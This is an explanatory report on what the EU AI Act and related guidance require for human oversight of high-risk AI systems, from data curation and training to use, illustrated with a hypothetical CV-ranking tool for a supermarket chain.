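# Human oversight duties for high-risk AI: what the law requires in development and in use

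## What is human oversight, and at which stages could it apply?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system, correct it when it goes wrong and can stop it. Lawmakers use it where a system's mistake could deprive someone of a job or a loan, or harm their health. It is one of the main duties in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier systems.

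The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. An AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment. This second category includes some medical devices.

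Most of the duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

### The life of a hiring tool

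For example, if a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain licenses it, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The firm's product team first decides what the tool's score should predict. It could choose "past recruiters invited this person to interview" or "this person was still in the job, and well rated, a year later". The two targets will rank the same people differently, and a tool trained on the interview target will pick up recruiters' habits, good and bad. A manager or an outside adviser could object at this stage and would need only a meeting to do so. The team also settles the intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider says the system is meant, and many of the later legal duties depend on that choice.

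The next stage is data curation. The firm's data staff collect old applications, perhaps 50,000 from several client companies, clean them up and label each one as invited or not invited. Somebody with access to these records could count the applicants over 55 or read a sample of the rejections. If they found that one client's recruiters had turned down nearly everyone with a gap in employment, they could throw out that client's records. They could also refuse to let training begin.

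In training, engineers run a program that repeatedly scores the applications, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody approves individual adjustments, because there are far too many and a single one means nothing by itself. Engineers can instead watch aggregate measures, change the settings or the target, save intermediate versions for inspection and halt the run. Overseeing training therefore differs from overseeing a shortlist, where each item is a decision about a person that a human can disagree with.

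Testers then try the model on applications that the engineers held back from training. They can compare how often men and women, or native and non-native speakers, rank in the top tenth, and they can block the release if they find the results unacceptable. This gives them real control, but only after the firm has paid for the data and the training.

At release, an executive signs off and the firm gives the chain a working tool with instructions. The chain can also intervene at this stage by declining to buy the tool or insisting on a trial first.

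When the tool is in use, a recruiter might open a ranked list of 300 applicants for one vacancy. The recruiter can read the applications at the bottom, move somebody up, ignore the ranking or ask for the tool to be switched off. But the recruiter cannot see the old labels, and can tell little from a single list about whether the tool generally marks applicants down for employment gaps.

Some months later, the firm retrains the model on new records, including the chain's own recent decisions, which its recruiters made when they could see the old ranking. The tool is now under development at the firm while still in use at the chain. This overlap is awkward for any rule that applies to only one stage.

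### Three things under one name

The phrase "human oversight" can refer to three different arrangements in this story.

Oversight in use means that people, such as the recruiter, monitor a running system and correct, override or stop it. The duty to design for oversight means that the software firm must build the tool so that the recruiter can do this, for instance by showing why an application ranks low and letting the recruiter overrule the ranking. The firm meets this duty before release, but the oversight happens afterwards. Supervision of development means that people with authority check, change or halt data curation and training while they are under way, as the person who throws out the biased client's records does.

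Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers the recruiter's work and the firm's duty to make it possible. *Article 14*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This wording binds developers, but on its own it doesn't demand supervision of development, although it is easy to misread that way. For example, a firm could deliver clear explanations and an excellent override button without anyone having supervised the labelling. Separate articles on data, risk and quality management cover development.

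### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Another set of terms, which applies across these distinctions, classifies oversight by how closely a person is involved in each decision. An EU expert group set out the usual European version in 2019.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. At the supermarket chain, a recruiter would look at each case before a rejection was sent. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The chain might let the tool send rejections automatically and have a recruiter watch the rejection rates. A human in command makes decisions about the system as a whole, including whether to use it, for which vacancies, and when to set it aside. The chain's head of personnel would be the obvious person for this role.

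The expert group's definition of "on the loop" also included human intervention during the system's design cycle. However, the terms don't all apply equally well to development. "In the loop" fits poorly, because data curation has no stream of automated decisions and training has one that no person could follow. "In command" applies easily, since somebody can always decide whether a training run should go ahead.

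### A working definition, and where retraining fits

A more recent definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the "risks in the use of an AI system" for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The activity is deliberate only if an organisation gives people the role and trains them for it, so an employee happening to spot an error does not count as oversight. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

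Oversight can extend beyond a system's use. Besides correcting an output or halting a process, Gaube and colleagues list retraining and redesigning the system as interventions. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone watches individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, developers or technicians watch how the system behaves across many cases, often over days or weeks, and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual obligations and may also order retraining.

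Their worked hiring example resembles the ranking tool. A system trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded video interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when the applicant's first language isn't English and can lower the score. The hiring manager checks audio quality and error rates for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician monitors whether scores shift between subgroups and can stop the evaluation module. A compliance officer judges whether the problems that others report amount to unfairness, and can also stop the module and suggest fixes. Writing all this down showed that, with two designated overseers, each might leave a problem to the other.

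The systemic layer can therefore affect development, but only after release, because it begins with monitoring a system that already handles real applicants. In the hiring example, nobody is assigned to examine the 1,000 earlier applicants before the system learns from them. The paper comes closest to this kind of early oversight when it remarks that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, and that these might need guardrails before deployment.

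*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. An overseer may also monitor system performance or take engineering decisions, but the paper does not count those tasks as oversight. This suggests that a technician who retrains a model is doing engineering rather than overseeing it. The boundary is not sharp, because the paper does count adjusting a system's parameters to improve results as a form of influence that an overseer can have. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum helped write both papers, so the difference in definitions hardly reflects a dispute between rival schools. The term is unsettled, and whether it includes some work on the model depends on the definition used.

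Oversight can be divided more clearly by when it happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. For the ranking tool, whoever questions the prediction target works at design time, the recruiter with the list works at run time, and an auditor who goes through last quarter's rankings works at inspection time. Faas and colleagues study only run time because, they say, laws and policies increasingly require oversight at that stage. The label "design time" is too broad here, because it covers both building an override button and supervising the labelling of data, and Article 14 makes it important to keep these two apart.

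### What an overseer needs

Human oversight can exist in name only at any stage. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective at reducing risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button doesn't provide. The amount needed depends on the setting. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting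 to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of an admissions system could have the other three and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Intentions can go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These two roles conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

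The conditions were written for the overseer of a system, but they are presented as broad enough for many roles in building and running AI. When they are applied to the ranking tool, each stage has different handicaps, so moving oversight to an earlier stage would replace one set with another. The recruiter has full power over one application but almost none over the model, and sees individual cases without the patterns across them. The firm's head of data has great power over the model and can read the records, but has to guess how the finished tool will treat a given applicant. The head of data also has a role conflict like the personnel manager's, because the company has a launch date.

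### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and amended the Act, moving the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

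The lawmakers' stated reason was that both the technical standards and the national authorities were running late. The standards are still mostly missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management. (Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, companies that follow it enjoy a presumption of compliance.)

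The ranking tool falls under Annex III, so the high-risk duties generally apply from December 2027. If the firm lawfully puts the tool on the market before then, however, they apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a supermarket chain is not a public authority. A private employer could therefore keep using an older tool for years without the duties applying, depending on which changes count as significant.

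The Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules, including the one on human oversight. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law through delegated acts (secondary legislation), which must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves safeguards for workers uncertain. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

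The complaint looks weaker on timing, because under the new timetable the Annex I duties would not have reached machinery before 2 August 2028 anyway. The concern about content is harder to dismiss. The Commission has to reflect the Act's requirements and keep the level of protection consistent, but until it adopts the delegated acts, nobody can check whether a forklift driver will get the same oversight provisions as a recruiter.

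## What does EU law require of human oversight once a high-risk system is in use?

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system in use between its provider and its deployer. Article 14 covers what the provider must build and hand over, Article 26 covers what the deployer must do with it, and Article 27 requires some deployers to document their oversight arrangements. Data curation and training fall mainly under Articles 9 and 10, which cover risk and data.

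### What the provider must build

Article 14(1), which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces in full, sets the general requirement that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them in use. It mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so a provider that supplied only a written policy would struggle to comply.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a deployer uses the system as intended and under foreseeable misuse. The software firm therefore has to consider that a retail chain might use a tool built for shop-floor vacancies to rank store managers, or let it send rejections without the recruiter review that the instructions call for.

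Oversight matters "in particular" for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, transparency and accuracy. If the firm's testers find that the model marks people down for employment gaps, the firm can't leave the bias in and rely on the recruiter to correct it, because the other requirements still apply. The recruiter's role is to deal with risks that the firm couldn't remove or didn't notice. The firm can describe the known risks in the instructions, but the recruiter has to detect unnoticed faults from the rankings.

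Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as an override button, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the supermarket chain might have to arrange for a second recruiter to read every tenth rejection. In both cases the provider has to identify the measure before release, so the Act doesn't expect the chain to design oversight from scratch.

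The paragraph allows "either one or both" kinds, which on its own would let a provider build nothing in and rely entirely on the deployer's staff. The interface tools in paragraph 1 and the stop function in paragraph 4 make that hard to defend for most systems, but a provider still has a lot of room to choose the cheaper kind.

### What the recruiter must see, know and be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must deliver the system so that the people assigned to oversee it have them, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter with a ranked list of 300 applicants, the abilities would be roughly as follows.

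The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Understanding the tool includes knowing which applicants it performed badly for in testing, and knowing that its score predicts an interview invitation rather than success in the job, if that is the target the firm chose. Anomalies are harder to spot because one ranked list looks much like another, so the recruiter needs something to compare each list with, such as the make-up of the top tenth of applicants over the past year.

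The recruiter must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is weak because the provider only has to make awareness possible, for instance with a warning or training material. The provider doesn't have to show that the recruiter relies on the tool less, and whether awareness has that effect is a question for experiments.

The recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that explanations move from the general to the specific, use language suited to the reader and include counterfactuals. For example, the ranking tool might show that an applicant in 210th place would have come 40th without a two-year gap in employment. Such a counterfactual is probably the most useful thing the firm could show the recruiter, because it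 explains the ranking and gives a reason to doubt it.

The recruiter must also be able to decide not to use the tool for a vacancy, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding the ranking could mean reading the applications in order of arrival. Overriding it could mean moving somebody from 210th place into the interview pile, and reversing it could mean withdrawing a rejection that has already been sent. The recruiter must also be able to intervene in the tool's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Defining a safe state would take careful thought for an insulin pump, but for the ranking tool it is presumably one in which applications wait in a queue and no rejections are sent.

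Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Under paragraph 4, the recruiter gets epistemic access from being able to understand the system and interpret its output, and causal power from being able to override or stop it. Awareness of automation bias helps a little with self-control. Nothing in the paragraph concerns fitting intentions, so a recruiter who shares the prejudices in the old labels could have all five abilities and use none of them. The paragraph also does not let the recruiter see those labels.

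### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which compare faces or other bodily traits with a database to find out who somebody is. The measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of overseers. Paragraph 5 doesn't cover the ranking tool, so one recruiter may be enough to oversee it.

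A wide exception removes the two-person check for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would harm the person most.

Other safeguards still apply to some of these uses. When police run such a system over existing material in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts. Police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

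### What the deployer must do

*Article 26*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. The chain must use the tool according to the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't specify how much training is enough or how many lists one recruiter may handle. The chain is free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the measures the firm has indicated.

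Once the tool is in use, the chain has one data duty. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The chain writes the vacancy text and designs the application form, so it controls part of the input even though it can't choose who applies. If the form doesn't let applicants explain a career break, for example, the chain limits the information the tool receives. The firm is responsible under Article 10 for the 50,000 old applications used to train the model.

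The chain must also monitor the tool's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information back to the firm. The quality of this monitoring therefore depends on a document the firm wrote before release. If the firm instructs users to compare rejection rates by age every month, the chain has to do so. If it only instructs recruiters to watch for unusual results, the chain can probably meet its duty without ever calculating those rates.

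Suppose that over several months the chain's recruiters notice that the tool keeps ranking people returning from parental leave near the bottom. Each recruiter can move those applicants up, but the chain has further duties once it has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk in the Act's sense. It must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the firm or the distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on the market). If the chain identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the firm, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

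Reporting a problem and suspending the system is the strongest power that the Act attaches to oversight in use, but it depends on someone connecting individual cases. Five recruiters at a chain who each correct two or three lists a week may never discuss the errors they find. Even if they do, the chain's duty ends with the report and suspension. It can't inspect the training data, and Article 26 gives it no right to do so.

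The chain must also keep the tool's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months, so that an auditor can review them later. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers. Job applicants aren't workers of the chain yet, but a separate paragraph requires deployers of Annex III systems that help to make decisions about people to inform those people, so applicants can at least complain about the tool. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

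### What some deployers must write down

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess an Annex III system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reprints the amended text of July 2026, this duty applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

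The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do them. It must also describe how the deployer will implement the human oversight measures, "according to the instructions for use", and what will happen if the risks materialise, including complaint mechanisms. The deployer must send the result to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop, and update it when something changes.

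A city council that licensed the ranking tool would have to do all this. The supermarket chain would not, because it is a private company selling groceries. It must still have overseers, but Article 27 does not require it to tell an authority who they are or how they work. The applicants are in much the same position in both cases, so the difference is hard to justify by the risk to them and instead reflects a choice about which institutions should do the paperwork.

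### Before release, before first use, and after

A system can sit between release and first use for some time, and a few duties fall into that gap.

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Build in interface, override and stop functions (Article 14) | Provider | Before release |
| Identify measures for the deployer to carry out (Article 14) | Provider | Before release |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights and describe the oversight measures (Article 27) | Public bodies, private suppliers of public services, certain lenders and insurers | After release, before first use |
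| Inform workers and their representatives (Article 26) | Employers | After release, before use at the workplace |
| Assign overseers, check input data, monitor, keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer | During use |
| Suspend use and report (Article 26) | Deployer | During use, when a risk appears |

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, even if no one is using it yet. An authority could therefore find fault with the ranking tool's override function before any recruiter has used it, though it would be judging how well the function will serve recruiters when they do.

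AESIA goes further in its guide than the wording of Article 14. It recommends procedures for supervising a system from its conception onwards, run by a group of managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and it asks the provider to document how this governance works during development. This comes close to treating supervision of development as part of Article 14 oversight. However, the guide isn't binding, and AESIA calls monitoring in use "especially critical". The guide shows that a national authority considers the wider reading sensible, but it doesn't establish that the law requires it.

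### A human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class

All of these duties depend on the tool being high-risk. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a provider can't avoid them by promising that a person will always make the final decision. Classification under Annex III depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. If adding human oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape the Act's oversight duty by appearing to fulfil it.

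There is a narrower exit. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- it improves the result of something that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
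- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

Human involvement counts towards the exemption only where it helps the provider show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a mere improvement. The exemption is also unavailable if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

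One of the Commission's examples is a system nearly identical to the ranking tool. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores and lists such as "top 5 candidates", while recruiters remain free to review, override or supplement its recommendations. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could place candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities lower. In another example, software checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some applicants as high risk. This system is also classified as high-risk, even though the process formally includes human review, because the labels heavily influence who advances. Splitting a tool into modules that look harmless doesn't avoid the classification, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

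The ranking tool also seems to profile applicants under the draft's definition, since it processes their personal data to predict how suitable they are. If so, it cannot qualify for the exemption, however much the recruiter does.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. The draft covers only classification, so it does not explain how good an override function has to be. The Commission announces in the draft that it will issue further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and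 deployers, which would be the natural place to explain officially what Article 14 requires.

### The draft standard

The most likely place is a European standard. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), numbered prEN 18229-3, with a public enquiry until 7 October. In December 2025 AESIA listed human oversight under part 1, alongside logging and transparency, so the drafters have apparently moved it to a separate part since then. DIN sells the draft from €105.20. The free table of contents shows how the drafters have divided the subject but not what they require.

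DIN's draft lists three categories of measure in its contents. For retrospective review, someone at the chain would presumably go through last quarter's rankings. For alert-triggered intervention, the tool might notify a recruiter when hardly any applicants over 50 reach the top tenth. For continuous monitoring, a person would follow the tool as it works. These categories correspond loosely to ways of putting a human on the loop, and an employer could combine them.

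Several clauses before the choice of measures cover risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and the overload of overseers or conflicts in their work. It makes sense to ask about the timeframe first, because a recruiter may have days before rejections go out, while someone watching a medical device may have minutes. Another clause deals with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which evidently include systems that nobody could stop in time. A section on measures for the deployer includes "limitations on residual risk". This may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for the deployer's staff to handle, which Article 14 doesn't do explicitly.

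The intervention functions are disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state, which follow the verbs of Article 14 almost one for one. For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of one another. Independence matters because a second review adds little if the reviewer has seen the first reviewer's answer.

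None of the headings covers supervising data curation or model training. One mentions "training material", but that material is for the overseers. The standard seems likely to separate oversight from other requirements, as the Act does. The drafters may still change the text after the enquiry, and it isn't a harmonised standard yet, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

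The draft includes the heading "Testing for automation bias". AESIA describes in more detail how such a test could work, using what it calls a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes into operation, or later during staff training, and analyses how people respond. The mode must work only in test environments, because planted errors in live operation could cause real ones.

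AESIA's main example is a smart insulin pump. In forced error mode, the system proposes an unsuitable dose to the doctor based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In a second example, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the responsible official has to notice the error.

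For the ranking tool, the firm could move an applicant who meets every requirement down to 280th place and check whether the recruiter reads far enough to find them. This test is cheap and, unlike a warning label, produces a number. But people who know they are in a training session may look harder than they would during normal work, and the test covers only errors the firm has thought of. A bias the model learned from old labels would appear as a slight, consistent tilt across hundreds of lists, and a recruiter could catch every planted error without noticing it.

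### What "effective" could mean

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it doesn't define "effectively". Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, published a chapter on the article in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

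Authority is the easiest of these to put in writing. The firm supplies the override button, and the chain tells its recruiters they may use it.

To understand a high-risk system's output, the person overseeing it needs information from earlier stages of the process and from the companies that built the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a set of questions for providers of recruitment systems. They describe a pipeline in which software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numbers, scores the match and draws up a shortlist. A human recruiter comes in only after these four stages, to make the final decision. If the software misreads an applicant's CV at the first stage, the recruiter sees what looks like an ordinary low score. If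 the provider has built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, it may not know enough about that model to explain the score, and Punzi and colleagues warn that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

The deployer controls most of the overseer's working environment, including the time available. If one application takes four minutes to read, 300 take 20 hours. A recruiter with two hours for the vacancy can read only 30, probably the 30 ranked highest, despite having formal authority over all 300. The duty in Article 26 to give overseers "the necessary support" ought to cover time, but neither article mentions it.

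Fink, who studies public authorities, sees the same mismatch there. Civil servants can be formally responsible for decisions that they lack the time or understanding to influence, which in her view sets them up for failure. She argues that oversight works best when somebody defines its goal in advance and matches it to a task that people do well. That includes hearing the affected person, but not checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output. For example, a recruiter who telephones a rejected applicant might learn that a gap in employment was due to illness. The model lacked this information, and the recruiter can get it without understanding how the model works. Fink also warns against treating the human in the loop as a reason to relax other safeguards.

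*Judges-in-the-loop?* reaches a related conclusion about courts. If a court makes the judges who use a decision support system responsible for overseeing it under Article 26, they review each output and decide whether to follow it, but the article finds the whole task of oversight too big for them alone and proposes another way of involving them. The argument applies fairly well to recruiters, though judges have professional duties that recruiters lack. Article 26 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so the chain could have the recruiter check individual applications, an analyst monitor rejection rates and the head of personnel decide whether to suspend the tool.

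### How anyone could check compliance

An authority that inspects the chain would need a way to tell whether the chain's human oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of tests. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to establish whether the employer has made the overseer aware of automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

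A checklist is quick, but a company can tick every box while its recruiters approve whatever the tool suggests. It is also hard to decide where the list should end, since one could keep adding items about skills, shift lengths or working conditions. An empirical test measures whether oversight is effective, which is the law's concern, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or user research. The result may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled whether a company must repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

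Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by starting with a checklist and testing empirically where the answers are unclear. Their position paper contains no new data and does not specify how much of each to use. The forced error mode would fit somewhere between the two, since it measures behaviour but a chain could run it in an afternoon without hiring a psychologist.

They worry most about the lack of concrete standards. Small companies won't know whether they comply and may put off using AI. Almost any arrangement could also pass, because a company that has to justify its oversight after the fact can usually present it as the best option available. The new European standard may reduce this problem if its clause on automation bias sets a concrete threshold for compliance.

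Fairness will be harder to put into a standard, because a test of oversight needs known correct answers. A doctor can say which of the insulin pump's doses was wrong, but there is no agreed correct order for 300 job applicants, and the definitions of fairness that might supply one can't all be satisfied at once. An inspector could establish that the recruiter found the strong candidate whom the firm had deliberately ranked 280th. The recruiter, the firm and the inspector might still disagree about whether the other 299 were ranked fairly.

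## What does EU law require of people while data are curated and a system is trained?

The software firm decides what the score predicts, which old applications the model learns from and how to label them before a recruiter opens the ranked list. The AI Act covers these decisions mainly in its articles on risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), documentation (Article 11), accuracy and robustness (Article 15) and quality management (Article 17). These articles require the firm to follow orderly processes, keep records and decide who is responsible for each part of the work, but they don't require it to appoint someone with the power to stop a training run.

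Suppose the firm's 50,000 old applications have two faults. The labels still reflect one client's habit of rejecting nearly everyone with an employment gap, and only 1,000 of the applications came from people over 55, of whom recruiters invited just 40. The Act has provisions that address both faults.

### Why the Act both excludes and regulates development

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems before their release, according to the marked-up copy of the amended Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Yet Article 10 sets many requirements for how a provider develops a system.

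The two are compatible because the duties attach to the product that the provider releases. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it has developed the system from suitable data, with the required testing and records. Recital 25 of the Act confirms that the exclusion doesn't relieve a provider of these requirements once a development project leads to a release. The firm could therefore train a model on carelessly labelled applications without breaching the Act, and the data rules would never apply if it scrapped the model. But if it later sold the tool, it would risk a fine for the careless labelling. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most such breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

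So an authority can't use the Act's high-risk rules to halt the training in spring. The firm still has good reason to comply early, because its staff would struggle to work out in autumn why they had dropped a particular client's records.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and development must still comply with other EU law. Job applications are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies from the moment the firm collects them. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can ban a company from processing personal data, which would stop the training. This is probably the strongest power EU law gives an outside body over an ordinary training run. But an authority would use it because the firm had mishandled personal data, and a lawfully collected data set can still produce an unfair ranking.

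Article 2(6) separately excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could build a ranking model to study bias and use it on invented CVs for years. Once somebody offered the model to employers, research would no longer be its sole purpose.

### What the firm must decide about its data

The Act distinguishes training, validation and testing data. Engineers use validation data to tune the learning process, for example by stopping training when the model begins to memorise old applications instead of learning general patterns.

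Under Article 10(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, training, validation and testing data sets "shall be subject to data governance and management ..." appropriate to the intended purpose. The sentence doesn't specify who carries out those practices.

The practices cover most of a data team's work. The firm has to address its design choices, how it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. For the ranking tool, that purpose was to fill particular vacancies at client companies, which is quite different from training a commercial product. The practices also cover preparing the data, including labelling and cleaning, and assessing whether the firm has enough suitable data.

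Another practice is to formulate assumptions about what the data measure and represent. This is the closest Article 10 comes to addressing the product team's choice of target. Someone at the firm has to state the assumption that an interview invitation stands for suitability for the job. The assumption looks shaky when stated plainly, and a colleague might object to it. But the firm only has to formulate the assumption, and no one has to approve it.

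The third paragraph of Article 10, quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Prejudiced labels probably don't count as errors, because a label of "not invited" is accurate if the recruiter did not invite the person, however bad the reason. An error in this sense would be a record that a clerk had attached to the wrong applicant.

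The prejudice falls under the bias provisions instead. The firm must examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. An employment gap is not a protected characteristic, but rejecting people for one can disadvantage women more than men, because more women take long parental leave. That could amount to indirect sex discrimination. Article 10 lets the firm choose its measures, which might include dropping the client's records, having other people relabel them or training the model to predict job performance.

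The shortage of older applicants falls under the provisions on representativeness, quantity and gaps. Two per cent of the applications come from people over 55, and the data can be inadequate even if this matches their share of all applicants in the sector. If the testers hold back a random tenth of the records, they get about 100 applicants over 55, of whom recruiters invited about four. If the model ranks two of those four badly, the testers can't tell whether that is a pattern or chance.

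Article 10 requires data sets to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The firm must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. It can fill them by combining data sets, for example by obtaining more applications from older people through other clients. Data must fit the setting, so applications for office jobs in Dublin would be a poor basis for ranking warehouse workers in Gdańsk.

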